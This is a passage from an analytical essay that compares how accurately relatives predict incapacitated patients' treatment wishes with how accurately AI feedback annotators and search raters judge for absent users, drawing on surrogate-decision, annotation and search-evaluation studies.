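Many of the scenarios gave no percentages, only words such as "unlikely" to describe the chance of recovery. For these, the rule predicted refusal if the wording was negative and acceptance if it was positive. It used no information about the patient, such as age, sex or religion.

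The researchers applied the rule to the scenarios from their review that had the necessary data. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. The comparison left out conditions without survey evidence, and many of the remaining scenarios involved the patient's current health or familiar subjects such as coma and resuscitation. The comparison was still fair, because the rule and the surrogates were scored on the same scenarios, but it doesn't show how well such a rule would do on conditions that the public has never been asked about.

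An earlier study reached a similar result with a different kind of rule. In *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices* (2000), Smucker, Houts and colleagues asked 401 outpatients aged 65 or over about four treatments in nine illness scenarios. Each patient's chosen surrogate predicted that patient's answers. The surrogates were no more accurate than a model that predicted the most common preference among the patients.

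In a follow-up, the model did better than the surrogates. Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002), in *Predicting Elderly Outpatients’ Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, questioned healthy older outpatients and their surrogates three times over two years. By the end, 4 of the model's original 27 items no longer qualified and 5 new ones did, and every change was toward refusing treatment. Even the original model, by then two years out of date, predicted patients' current wishes better than surrogates did. Adding facts such as age and gender did not change its lead. Unlike the rule based on national surveys, this model came from the answers of the same group of patients it predicted, so a hospital would need to collect comparable answers from its own patients to get the same advantage.

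Relatives' accuracy can look impressive when researchers don't report what a simple rule would have scored. A 2013 study, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, presented 200 pairs of patients and surrogates with four decisions about stroke treatment. Overall agreement was 76.5%, better than the 68% in the 2006 review. In the first scenario, a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always predicting "yes" would have scored 97.5%. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who refused it. In the second scenario, surrogates were right 87% of the time about whether patients would prefer a procedure to remove the clot, but always predicting "no" would have scored 90.5%.

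Meier and colleagues' data contain a similar case. While 94.6% of people would forgo life-prolonging treatment if recovery were unlikely, only 81.3% correctly predicted their partner's answer. Another 8.4% were wrong, and the remaining tenth or so said they had no idea. Excluding that last group, about 91% were right, which is still less accurate than guessing that every partner would forgo treatment.

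### Why relatives predict their own wishes

Relatives' best-documented mistake is *projection*, predicting another person's preference from one's own. A daughter who would hate to live on a ventilator assumes that her father would hate it too. Projection is easy, requires no information about him, and gives the right answer if the two of them agree.

How well it works depends on how many people share each view. Suppose 70% of people would refuse a treatment, and a stranger picked at random predicts a patient's answer by consulting her own wishes. As in the earlier calculation of chance agreement, both would refuse in 49% of cases and both would accept in 9%, so she would be right 58% of the time. In general, if a share *p* of people would refuse, then

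accuracy of a random stranger who projects = p² + (1 − p)².

Suppose 70% of patients would refuse a treatment, and a stranger assumes that each patient shares her own preference. She is right for 70% of patients if she would refuse the treatment herself, and for 30% if she would accept it. Strangers' average accuracy is therefore never higher than the 70% achieved by predicting refusal for everyone. Predictions are least accurate for patients with unusual wishes, because only 30% of strangers would share the view of a patient who wants the treatment.

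Relatives might share each other's views more often than this, since they aren't strangers. We can check this with the Wisconsin data. The last row of the table below is calculated from the shares of graduates and spouses who wanted to stop treatment.

| Way of predicting a spouse's answer | Severe pain | Cognitive impairment |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict "stop treatment" | 79.9% | 92.5% |
| The partner's actual prediction | 74.1% | 87.0% |
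| The partner's own preference | 70.8% | 87.1% |
| The preference of a random participant | 67% | 86% |

Husbands and wives agreed with each other only slightly more often than randomly paired participants. In the pain scenario, the partner's prediction was about three points more accurate than using the partner's own preference as the prediction, and in the cognitive impairment scenario it was no more accurate. So what these people knew about their spouses, beyond the fact that they were probably alike, barely improved their predictions.

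Moorman and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allowed for errors in people's answers. In the model, predictions depended more on the wishes of the person predicting than on those of the spouse. A graduate's underlying preference had an estimated correlation of 0.85 with what the graduate said they wanted for themselves, and 0.74 with what the graduate said their spouse wanted.

Fagerlin et al. (2001), in *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments*, found the same pattern in two studies, one of 60 college students predicting a parent's wishes and one of 361 older outpatients and their chosen surrogates. Surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the other person's, and most of their errors came from projecting, or wrongly assuming that the other person wanted what they would want. Yet surrogates who projected were right more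 often than those who predicted the opposite of what they wanted for themselves. If most people project most of the time, projection will account for most of their correct predictions as well as most of their errors. Telling surrogates to ignore their own wishes therefore won't make them more accurate unless they have something better to base their predictions on.

People project even when they are asked not to. One explanation that Moorman and colleagues discuss is that we first decide what we would want and then adjust for how the other person differs from us. Either step can go wrong. A healthy daughter may misjudge how she would feel in severe pain, and she may also underestimate how different her father is. Closeness could make the second error worse, because couples may become overconfident that they know each other and may want to believe they agree.

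Relatives can also confuse the patient's wishes with their own hopes for the patient. A woman might refuse resuscitation for herself but want it for her father. Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, looked at surrogates who had wrongly predicted the wishes of seriously ill hospital patients. Of the 144 who were wrong about resuscitation, 62.5% had predicted what they wanted for the patient. Of the 294 who were wrong about whether the patient would put extending life before relieving pain, 88.4% had done so. Each question had only two possible answers, so a random guess would match the surrogate's hopes about half the time. This makes the resuscitation result much weaker evidence than the other one.

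### Predicting for a partner and deciding for a partner

Surrogates might not follow their own predictions of a patient's wishes when they make decisions for the patient. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, studied predictions and decisions separately. Their participants were 153 people in the UK, aged 18 to 80 and all in relationships. Participants imagined a life-threatening illness that would kill them unless they had a long and burdensome treatment. If the treatment worked, they would return to their current health. If it failed, they would survive but be bedbound in one scenario and unaware in the other.

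The chance that the treatment would work fell from 90% to 10% in steps of ten points, and participants said at each step whether they would accept it. The point where a person switched from accepting to refusing counted as their limit. Everyone went through the scenarios three times, in random order: once deciding for themselves, once deciding for their partner, and once predicting what their partner would decide.

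On average, people's predictions of their partner's choices were close to their own choices, and the gap of 1.9 percentage points could easily be due to chance. But they accepted treatment for their partner at a chance of success 6.7 points lower than they would accept for themselves, and 4.8 points lower than they predicted their partner would accept. With these average gaps, a man who would accept the treatment for himself down to a 40% chance of success would predict that his wife's limit was about 38%, but would accept it on her behalf down to about 33%.

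The match between participants' predictions and their own choices is consistent with projection but doesn't prove it. The two averages would also have matched if every participant had predicted perfectly and partners were, on average, like participants. The study couldn't settle this because the researchers didn't question the partners. The gap between prediction and decision is the more important result, because both came from the same person. Participants gave their predictions about twice as much weight as their own preferences when deciding, but then shifted towards keeping the partner alive.

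In a smaller study, *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020), the same team questioned both partners in 12 older couples. Again, people accepted more treatment for their partner than for themselves, by about nine points. Their decisions were furthest from their partner's wishes when a failed treatment would leave the partner bedbound or unaware, and closer when failure meant death. In interviews afterwards, nearly everyone said they had tried to do what their partner would want. When they weren't sure what that was, they relied on past experience, on how they had decided for themselves, and on what they thought would be good for their partner or for themselves. They also wanted to give their partner a better chance of living. The numbers are imprecise because there were so few couples. They also exclude one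 couple with very unusual preferences, though including that couple did not change the direction of the results.

### Whether relatives' errors lean towards treatment

These two studies suggest that relatives' decisions lean towards treatment, but it is less clear that their predictions do. Relatives will make errors in both directions, and their predictions lean towards treatment only if they predict it more often than patients want it. In the earlier 100-person example, a third of the predictions were wrong, but the two kinds of error were equally common, so the predictions didn't lean either way.

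The Wisconsin couples come close to that. In the pain scenario, 20.1% of spouses wanted to continue treatment and their partners predicted 19.8%. In the cognitive impairment scenario, the figures were 7.5% and 9.3%, a small lean towards treatment. In the 2013 stroke study, surrogates leaned the other way on the clot-removal procedure, predicting that 11 of the 200 patients would want it when 19 did. But that was a choice between two treatments, so it is weak evidence of how relatives behave when the alternative is letting someone die.

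Other findings are mixed on whether surrogates generally err towards too much treatment. Batteux and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, cite earlier research in which surrogates tended to predict that patients would want treatment, so they were more accurate for patients who did. Clayton and colleagues list a 2010 study by Schmid and colleagues of people who had done little end-of-life planning. In that study, White surrogates tended to err towards too much treatment and Black surrogates towards too little.

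If relatives' lean toward treatment really is in their decisions rather than their predictions, the wording of a doctor's question matters. A daughter who is asked "What do you want us to do?" instead of "What would your father say?", the only one of the two questions that requests substituted judgment, may be more likely to choose treatment.

### How far the results apply to real decisions

Incapacitated patients can't say what they want, so nobody can compare a surrogate's real decision with the patient's wishes at that moment. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates are less accurate in real cases than in studies, because they may struggle to understand the medical facts and have to reason while distressed and grieving. The shift towards treatment in decisions also suggests this. But a real case is much more specific than a two-sentence scenario, and the daughter can ask the doctors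 questions, talk to her father's friends and take a few days to think. These advantages are plausible, but the studies described here don't measure them.

Using healthy volunteers may affect surrogates' accuracy less than expected. Sulmasy and colleagues' surrogates, most of whom spoke for patients with terminal diagnoses, were about as accurate as the average in the 2006 review. Moorman and colleagues also found that people whose spouse had a serious illness predicted no better than other participants. However, they defined serious illness broadly, including anyone who had ever been diagnosed with diabetes, cancer, heart disease or a stroke.

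Using healthy volunteers is a bigger problem, because the answers that surrogates are trying to match are themselves guesses. A man of 65 who says he would refuse treatment if he couldn't recognise his family has never been in that state, and his wishes may change once he is ill. His daughter could match his answer on the questionnaire and still be wrong about what he wants later, or she could fail to match it and be right.

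Recruitment probably makes surrogates look more accurate than they are, because people who have planned for the end of life are more likely to volunteer for a study about it. The Wisconsin survey largely avoided this, since its participants had joined a general study decades earlier, but nearly all of them were white and every graduate had finished high school. In the Swiss survey, couples may have filled in the questionnaires together, which would inflate the scores.

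Two-way questions also leave out the conditions on a preference and its strength. A father might accept a ventilator for a week but no longer, or lean slightly towards stopping treatment without minding much if doctors continued. In a study with only "continue" and "stop" as answers, a wrong prediction about a mild preference counts as much as one about something he has cared about all his life. Batteux and colleagues' method preserves more of this information by finding the chance of success at which a person would give up.

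Studies also differ in how they handle "I don't know" answers. Moorman and colleagues left them out of their calculations, although 9.3% of people gave this answer for the pain scenario and 6.8% for cognitive impairment. Another analysis of the same couples, listed by Clayton and colleagues, counted these people separately and found accuracy between 62% and 77%. In a hospital, the answer is useful because if the daughter admits she doesn't know, the staff can look for other evidence of her father's wishes or consider his best interests. If a study forces her to guess, researchers can't tell a surrogate who is mistaken from one who would have asked for help.

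A correct prediction also doesn't guarantee the right care. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a 2026 review, mentions a study in which patients' stated wishes about end-of-life care agreed with the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with the 68% for surrogates because it concerns medical records, but it suggests that some patients receive unwanted care for reasons unrelated to their relatives' beliefs.

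In the Swiss survey, people's confidence that they knew their partner's wishes was only a weak guide to their accuracy, though hospital staff may be tempted to rely on a relative's confidence because they can't check the prediction. More than 80% of people thought they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well. Those who felt they knew their partner's general wishes very well picked the exact answer for about 0.7 more of the 11 aspects than those who felt they knew them badly. Among people who believed they knew their partner's preferences, up to 42% were wrong about whether the partner cared about choosing where to die.

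## What annotators' judgments for absent users have shown

Annotators usually know nothing about a user except what the prompt contains. Relatives in the patient studies, by contrast, have decades of shared history with the patient but no words from the patient about the specific case. Few studies have checked whether annotators choose what the absent user would choose, and companies did not always instruct them to do so.

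### Instructions to annotators

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to do their best to infer what each prompt's writer intended, and to skip prompts that were too unclear. The written instructions for the final evaluations defined a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention. It should answer the question the user meant to ask, even if they worded it badly, and it shouldn't invent context. For example, if a user wants a polite reply to an email, the answer shouldn't assume the user is busy this time but free next weekend.

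This is close to substituted judgment. For borderline cases, however, the same instructions told annotators to ask which answer they themselves would prefer to get from an assistant helping with the task. Annotators who do this imagine having the user's task but keep their own tastes, which is a form of projection.

Annotators had to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The researchers had earlier asked them whether each answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because annotators had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer.

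For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic did not define "helpful" or "harmless", and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words "as they see fit". The workers also wrote the prompts, chatting with the model and choosing between two possible replies at every turn. *Constitutional AI* (2022) explains that the company collected judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and that for the harmlessness judgments it asked workers to try to provoke harmful replies. Anthropic then began to replace the human harmlessness labels with a model's own judgments.

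A worker who picks the more helpful reply to their own message gives a first-person label and doesn't have to guess what a stranger meant. But someone paid to think of things to ask may want different answers than someone with a real problem would, and the company still used the worker's choice to decide which replies other people would receive.

Coyne interprets the two projects as giving annotators different roles. OpenAI's annotators extended the researchers' judgment. The company selected them partly for agreeing with researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement, and researchers answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic selected workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and treated their choices as independent evidence. Coyne also describes a role in which annotators have authority because they represent the public. These roles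 largely leave out the individual user, since annotators answer to the designers, the facts or the community.

Neither set of instructions is still current, and laboratories seem to disclose less about what they do now. Anthropic recently described its human reviewers without explaining whose idea of helpfulness they should apply. No major laboratory appears to have published the full annotator instructions for its 2025 or 2026 models.

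Academic accounts suggest that annotators still have a lot of freedom. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) describe the usual task as choosing the better output "with limited instructions". In their example, a user complains of tiredness, and three annotators all want answers to be accurate, refer people to experts and reduce anxiety, but they rank these aims differently and so prefer different answers. In two public datasets of safety preferences, Buyl and colleagues found that annotators had excessive discretion and often used it arbitrarily.

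### Agreement between annotators

The annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high. They are too high for widespread guessing, since people choosing at random between two answers would agree only half the time.

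They reveal much less about whether annotators agreed with users. Suppose two annotators each choose between two answers. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them matches the user. Whenever they agree, either both match the user or neither does. If *A* is their rate of agreement and *q* is the share of agreed cases in which both match the user, then

average accuracy = (1 − A) / 2 + A × q.

With agreement of 72.6%, average accuracy could be anywhere from 13.7%, if the annotators were wrong every time they agreed, to 86.3%, if they were right every time they agreed. Neither extreme is likely, but agreement limits how accurately annotators can match users on average, and even high agreement doesn't guarantee a close match.

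Annotators can agree because they share a mistake. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from web search. Some people type a query only to reach a particular website. If raters don't realise this, they will all fail to reward the search engine for finding that site, and collecting more labels from the same raters won't correct the error.

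Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained on some annotators' choices could predict the choices of others. It predicted the choices of annotators outside its training data 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for those inside it. The annotators' preferences were therefore fairly similar, but the test included only annotators, so it did not measure how well their preferences matched those of users.

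Ordinary quality control also doesn't test whether annotators' judgments match those of absent users. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe expert checks as the industry's usual method, but argue that these work poorly for preferences because two careful people can legitimately disagree. They propose checking whether each annotator's own judgments are consistent, which should catch carelessness.

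In their model, if 70% of the population prefers answer A, an ideal annotator has a 70% chance of choosing A, like a person drawn at random from the population. This annotator matches a random user only 58% of the time, the same rate as the stranger who projects in the patient example. Even an annotator who does the job perfectly could therefore disagree with the user about four times in ten.

### Customers who felt relieved and sounded grateful

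Labat, Demeester and Hoste measured both kinds of agreement on the same messages in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025). They had 179 people play customers with problems involving flights, online shopping, travel bookings or telecoms. The customers thought they were chatting with a bot, but a person wrote the replies and tried to steer their mood. Each customer later marked the emotions in their first conversation, and three outsiders labelled one conversation from each customer, 838 messages in all.

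The researchers used *Krippendorff's alpha*, which, like Cohen's kappa, adjusts for chance, but can handle more than two judges and labels that partly overlap:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The outsiders disagreed with each other about 39% as much as chance would predict (an alpha of 0.61), and with the customers about 79% as much (an average alpha of 0.21).

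The outsiders agreed almost perfectly about which messages expressed gratitude, with a kappa of 0.96, probably because customers wrote things like "thank you". But in 56% of the cases where anyone marked gratitude, only the outsider did, and both the outsider and the customer did in 28%. Customers sometimes reported relief where outsiders saw gratitude. Outsiders mostly missed relief, fear and admiration, which only the customer reported in over 70% of cases.

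Some of the gap may come from how people used the labels. Outsiders often marked "desire" where customers didn't, perhaps because they counted any request as a desire. The customers were also acting out invented problems, and most were in their early twenties. Someone who misreads a customer's mood can also still know which reply the customer would prefer. Even so, the study shows that trained outsiders can agree with each other far more than with the person they are describing.

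### Predicting a stranger's survey answers

Dong and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of whether strangers can predict someone's preferences. They took 300 cases from OpinionQA, a dataset of Americans' answers to Pew Research surveys. For each case, three people recruited online read a profile of the respondent, chose which of two answers the respondent would have given, and rated their certainty from 1 to 100. The majority vote counted as the human prediction. GPT-4 received the same instructions.

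| | Human majority vote | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 cases | 63.3% (190) | 62.3% (187) |
| High-certainty cases | 71.4% (30 of 42) | 79.2% (38 of 48) |
| Other cases | 62.0% (160 of 258) | 59.1% (149 of 252) |

Overall, the humans and GPT-4 differ by three cases, which is negligible. The observed gap is larger in high-certainty cases, but there are so few of these that true accuracy could be anywhere from about 58% to 85% for the humans and about 68% to 91% for GPT-4. The humans and GPT-4 also chose their own high-certainty cases, so the two figures cover different sets of cases.

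The majority vote of three annotators was more accurate than single annotators were, so it overstates how well one person judges. Any two annotators agreed only about 60% of the time. InstructGPT's annotators mostly judged alone, so a single annotator's accuracy is the closer comparison.

Most of the profile added little to GPT-4's accuracy. On a larger set of 3,015 survey answers, the model was right 63.4% of the time with the full profile and 58.8% of the time when given only the person's religion. The researchers attribute this to "persona sparsity", meaning that the available facts are often irrelevant to the question. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, doesn't help much in predicting which drinks they like.

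GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its scores are not a guide to what current models can do. The human result is also more than two years old, but people's ability to judge strangers has presumably changed less. Its main weakness is that it comes from about 30 annotators and one kind of question. Newer human baselines for this task are scarce. Labat and colleagues' study is more recent, but it concerns emotions.

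Dong and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on PRISM, where people had rated chatbot answers, a task much closer to AI feedback than answering a political survey. GPT-4 picked the answer the person preferred 72.7% of the time, whether it had the full profile or knew only the person's religion. The researchers explain that one answer was often so much better than the other that the person's characteristics hardly mattered. A stand-in can therefore do fairly well on chatbot answers by recognising quality, without understanding the user. The experiment did not test whether a judge would do better with the person's own past judgments, because the demographic profiles contained none.

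### Searchers and outside raters

Search companies have studied this problem longer than chatbot companies have. They pay raters to judge results for other people's queries, and the raters often can't tell what the searcher wanted.

In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (2013), Chouldechova and Mease asked paid raters to contribute queries from their own Google histories and collected 23,530. They showed raters two sets of ten results for a query and asked which set they would prefer if they were the user who issued it. Each query went to its owner and five other raters, and nobody was told whose query it was.

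In five experiments, the researchers made one set worse on purpose. A correct answer therefore meant choosing the better set, whether or not that matched the owner's choice. The table gives the number of judgments needed to show which set was better.

| What made the worse set worse | Owners | Other raters |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 42nd to 50th results in place of its 12th to 20th | 19 | 24 |
| Two high results swapped with two lower ones | 191 | 322 |
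| The 11th and 12th results moved up to second and third | 60 | 60 |
| The 21st result inserted in fifth place in an already weak list | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| Results for the query with its third word removed | 24 | 43 |

Owners scored higher on average in all five experiments, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first, second and fifth rows. The differences were also small. On a scale from −1 (always choosing the worse set) to +1 (always choosing the better one), the largest was about 0.05, equivalent to changing about one judgment in 40 from wrong to right.

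Query owners saved the most effort when the worse set of results came from a shortened query, such as "Chase Freedom double warranty" for "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty", plausibly because the owner knows how much the missing word matters. When the researchers moved weaker results near the top, other raters did just as well as owners.

A sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering. Outside raters disliked it, but data from live users and the owners' judgments were both much closer to neutral. The researchers didn't reveal what the change was, so nobody outside Google can check the result. If it is right, outside raters would have misled the company about whether users minded the change, and hiring more of them would have made the company more confident in the wrong answer.

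The study has other limits. Raters chose which queries to share, and those queries had about half the usual rate of spelling errors. Many raters didn't finish, so between 39% and 55% of the queries in each experiment were usable. The search results weren't personalised, and Chouldechova and Mease predict that query owners' advantage would grow if they were, perhaps until other raters' judgments became useless for many experiments.

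Thomas and colleagues compared raters' judgments directly with searchers' own preferences at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Employees, contractors and members of the public had marked results for their own searches as good, neutral or bad, which gave about 2.5 million pairs of a better and a worse result. Compared with typical crowdworkers, the best-trained crowdworkers were 19% more accurate at predicting the searchers' preferences, Microsoft employees were 24% more accurate, and GPT-4 was 28% more accurate.

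These figures are relative, and the researchers don't give the underlying accuracy. A 28% improvement could mean going from 50% to 64% or from 70% to 90%. They also chose the best-performing of several prompts for GPT-4, and their test cases included descriptions of what the searcher needed. They expect labels to be less accurate for ordinary queries without such descriptions. Still, the results show that outsiders' accuracy varies with training and the choice of judge.

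Thomas and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on an older public collection in which the person who wrote each query had judged the documents. Adding a short description of the query raised the model's kappa by 0.01 on average, and adding an explanation of which documents should count as relevant raised it by 0.06. Asking the model to score topic and trustworthiness separately raised it by 0.21. The query apparently already contained most of the information the model needed, though the model's training data may also have included information about this collection.

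### Predicting what another group finds offensive

Annotators sometimes have to judge for a whole group of people. Weerasooriya and colleagues introduced the idea of *vicarious offense* in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023). They asked people whether a comment offended them and whether it would offend people with different politics. Asking people to label on behalf of a group they don't belong to is now called *vicarious annotation*.

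Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, analysed labels for 2,338 comments on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Independents were better than Republicans at predicting what would offend Democrats, and better than Democrats at predicting what would offend Republicans. The choice of outsiders would therefore matter if a company had to rely on them.

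Republicans also agreed with each other more when predicting Democrats' reactions than when reporting their own. A shared stereotype would produce this pattern whether or not it was accurate, which is another reason not to treat agreement as evidence of accuracy.

People within each group often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha for their own reactions was 0.18 among Democrats, 0.14 among Republicans and 0.21 among Independents. One comment insulted Democrats while complaining about how officials count Covid deaths. About two thirds of the Democrats found it offensive, compared with 78% of the Republicans and all of the Independents. One comment proves little, but an annotator who assumed that Democrats would be the most offended by it would have been wrong. Even an annotator who predicted perfectly what most Democrats think would be wrong about many individual Democrats.

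Researchers can also model the affected group's reactions instead of asking outsiders to guess them. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) presents a model that predicts how members of the group targeted by a text would rate it. The model's predictions were 22% better than a baseline's. A moderation system could use these predictions to flag texts on which the target group probably disagrees with most annotators. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that companies might give more weight to annotators from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group.

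### From patients to users

Relatives, who have known the patient for years, match patients' answers about 68% of the time. Annotators have never met the user, but this may reduce their accuracy less than expected, since the Wisconsin couples' knowledge of each other barely improved their predictions.

Unlike the relatives in the patient studies, annotators also have the user's own account of what they want, in the prompt. This helps more with a request like "Make this paragraph shorter" than with the earlier request for five ideas to regain enthusiasm for a career, which leaves annotators much more to guess.

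People also agree on much of what makes an answer good. Almost everyone wants working code and a summary that matches the article, much as most people in the patient studies would refuse life support in a permanent coma. This agreement makes guessing the majority preference more accurate, so annotators can be right more often than relatives without understanding individuals any better. The PRISM result fits this explanation.

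Annotators' tasks also vary more than surrogates' decisions. The surrogate studies dealt mostly with life-saving treatment, and accuracy still depended heavily on the scenario. InstructGPT's prompts included requests for stories, summaries, answers to questions and conversation. A single accuracy figure for annotators would therefore depend even more on which tasks the researchers included.

Unlike an incapacitated patient, a user can say whether she wants a blunt answer or a gentle one, so an annotator's guess should often be compared with the user's own reply to a short question. Evidence that surrogates are better than nothing doesn't justify using annotators when the user is available to ask.

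Mistakes also have different consequences. If a daughter misjudges her father's wishes, one patient suffers. An annotator's mistake goes into a reward model with thousands of other labels, and its effect depends on whether other annotators make the same mistake. Suppose annotators are right about 70% of the time, and consider two ways they could be wrong:

- **Scattered errors.** On every kind of prompt, a random 30% of the labels are wrong. The reward model still learns to prefer the right answer each time, by about 0.85 points under the formula given earlier, because ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.
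- **Shared errors.** Annotators are always right on 70% of prompts and always wrong on the other 30%, which come from users who want blunt advice. The reward model learns to give all of those users the wrong answer.

Both groups of annotators are equally accurate, but only the second group harms users systematically. Average accuracy is a reasonable summary of how many patients would get what they wanted when surrogates decide for them, but with annotators it is more important to know which users the errors affect.

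### Facts, style and contested values

How much companies can learn from the patient studies depends on what the annotator is judging. The studies are of little use for judging factual correctness. Whether two drugs interact doesn't depend on what the user wants to be true, so the annotator needs expertise rather than insight into the user. Expert checks make sense here, and Coyne considers agreement between annotators a suitable check when they are all trying to identify the same fact.

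InstructGPT's instructions asked for clear language and warned against rambling and repetition, and an annotator's own reaction is probably a good guide to those aspects of style. People differ more about length, warmth and bluntness. On these, an annotator who projects their own preferences will on average do worse than one who picks what most users prefer. The medical research offers useful methods here, especially the majority baseline and the attention to projection, but its 68% figure doesn't apply. The stakes are also usually lower, because a user who gets a long answer can ask for a shorter one.

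The patient studies are most informative about contested values, such as how an answer should treat abortion or assisted dying. On these questions, as with life support, people who accept the same facts can want different things, and a stand-in may have little to go on except their own view. Dong and colleagues' survey test is the closest AI evidence, and its 63.3% is not far from the relatives' 68%, but the similarity may be a coincidence because the questions and baselines were different. The test also doesn't show whether the annotators were projecting their own views. The vicarious-offense data would be better for checking this, because the same people reported their own reactions and predicted other people's.

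Suppose a user asks whether her country allows assisted dying and whether it should. One answer gets the law right but lectures her, while another is tactful but describes an outdated law. An annotator choosing between them has to weigh accuracy against tone and their own moral views, and the label doesn't record how. Coyne mainly recommends splitting such judgments into separate questions and choosing annotators, instructions and checks to suit each one. A lawyer could then check the law, and a survey could measure how much detail people want. Neither task would require guessing what this user believes about assisted dying.

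## Choosing the judge and whether closeness helps

Neither a lawyer nor a survey can settle some questions, such as whether a particular user would prefer a blunt answer. Someone has to guess, and the obvious choice is a person close to the user. Hospitals also assume that closeness helps when they ask a patient's family what the patient would want.

But "close" can mean at least four things:

- The person chose the judge, as when a patient names a surrogate in advance.
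- The two are related by blood or marriage.
- They have known each other for a long time.
- They share a background, such as age, gender, race or religion.

A wife who decides for her husband may be close to him in several ways at once, so her accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of closeness helps. An annotator and a user usually have at most a shared background.

### Named surrogates, default surrogates and doctors

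*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, the 2006 review behind the 68% figure, found that surrogates chosen by patients predicted their wishes no more accurately than the next of kin did. This is surprising, since a man presumably knows which of his children understands him.

There are two plausible reasons. Many people name the relative whom the hospital would have asked anyway, so the two groups may not differ much. People may also choose a surrogate for good reasons that don't make that person better at guessing their wishes, such as living nearby, staying calm in a crisis or being willing to argue with doctors.

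Shalowitz and colleagues note that several studies found doctors even less accurate than surrogates at predicting which treatments patients would want, although doctors know far more about the treatments than relatives do and have seen many patients make these choices. Medical expertise evidently doesn't make up for knowing less about the patient. But doctors and relatives differ in too many ways for this to show that kinship itself helps.

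### Spouses, parents and siblings

A better test is to compare different kinds of relatives. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019) recruited 90 family pairs at a hospital in Riyadh for *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*: 30 married couples, 30 parent-child pairs and 30 sibling pairs. The participants were hospital employees, outpatients and their companions. Their average age was 35, and most were in good health.

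Each person sorted 47 statements about the end of life into nine levels of priority. The statements included "I don't want to die alone" and "I want to die maintaining my sense of humor". Each person then sorted the statements again the way they thought their relative would.

People's predictions of a relative's ranking correlated at 0.68 with their own rankings but at only 0.42 with the relative's actual ranking. The second figure fell to 0.26 after the researchers adjusted for the predictor's own views. Even 0.26 may overstate how much people knew about their relatives in particular, because some priorities are common to nearly everyone and the adjustment doesn't fully remove what the predictor knows about people in general.

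On this measure, the three kinds of pairs were about equally accurate. Another measure was how often a prediction landed in the same group as the relative's real ranking, after similar rankings were grouped together. With seven groups, this happened for 55% of siblings, 38% of spouses and 32% of parents and children. Siblings also came first with five and nine groups, but by less. They led spouses by only 48% to 45% with five groups, and parents and children by only 45% to 43% with nine.

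Siblings also seemed best at predicting whether their relative would find four outcomes acceptable: not recognising family, being in constant untreatable pain, losing bowel control, and living in a nursing home until death. The averages and baselines in this table are calculated from the published percentages and counts.

| | Siblings | Spouses | Parents and children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about all four outcomes | 67% | 55% | 35% |
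| Average accuracy per outcome | 82% | 80% | 67% |
| Always predicting "unacceptable" | 86% | 85% | 65% |
| Confidence as a surrogate (0 to 4) | 3.22 | 3.54 | 3.30 |

Siblings and spouses scored below the majority baseline. Parents and children were the only pairs to beat it, though by a margin small enough to be luck. They look like the worst predictors because their relatives' answers were more varied and so harder to guess. Hammami and colleagues suggest that siblings did well because they are close in age. Judging by the baselines, siblings in this sample may instead have done well on these four questions because they mostly gave the same answer.

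Children predicted their parents' rankings better than parents predicted their children's, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.37. Kinship, length of acquaintance and similarity can't explain the difference, because each is the same in both directions. Perhaps the children had paid more attention, or the parents had talked more about how they wanted to die.

### Couples predicting each other's tastes

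Consumer researchers have studied acquaintance in more detail, usually by asking couples to predict each other's tastes. The stakes are much lower than in a hospital, so these studies are less relevant to medical surrogates but arguably more relevant to choosing between two chatbot answers.

*Older but not wiser* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd, 2010) compared 38 younger couples, together for about two years on average, with 20 older couples, together for about 41. Everyone rated 40 dishes, 40 films and 38 kitchen designs on a four-point scale, then predicted their partner's ratings. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

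| | Younger couples | Older couples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 42.2% | 36.5% |
| Always predicting the most popular rating in the age group | 40.6% | 44.1% |
| Share that people thought they got right | 61.6% | 62.0% |
| Correct when the partners' ratings matched | 57.9% | 56.4% |
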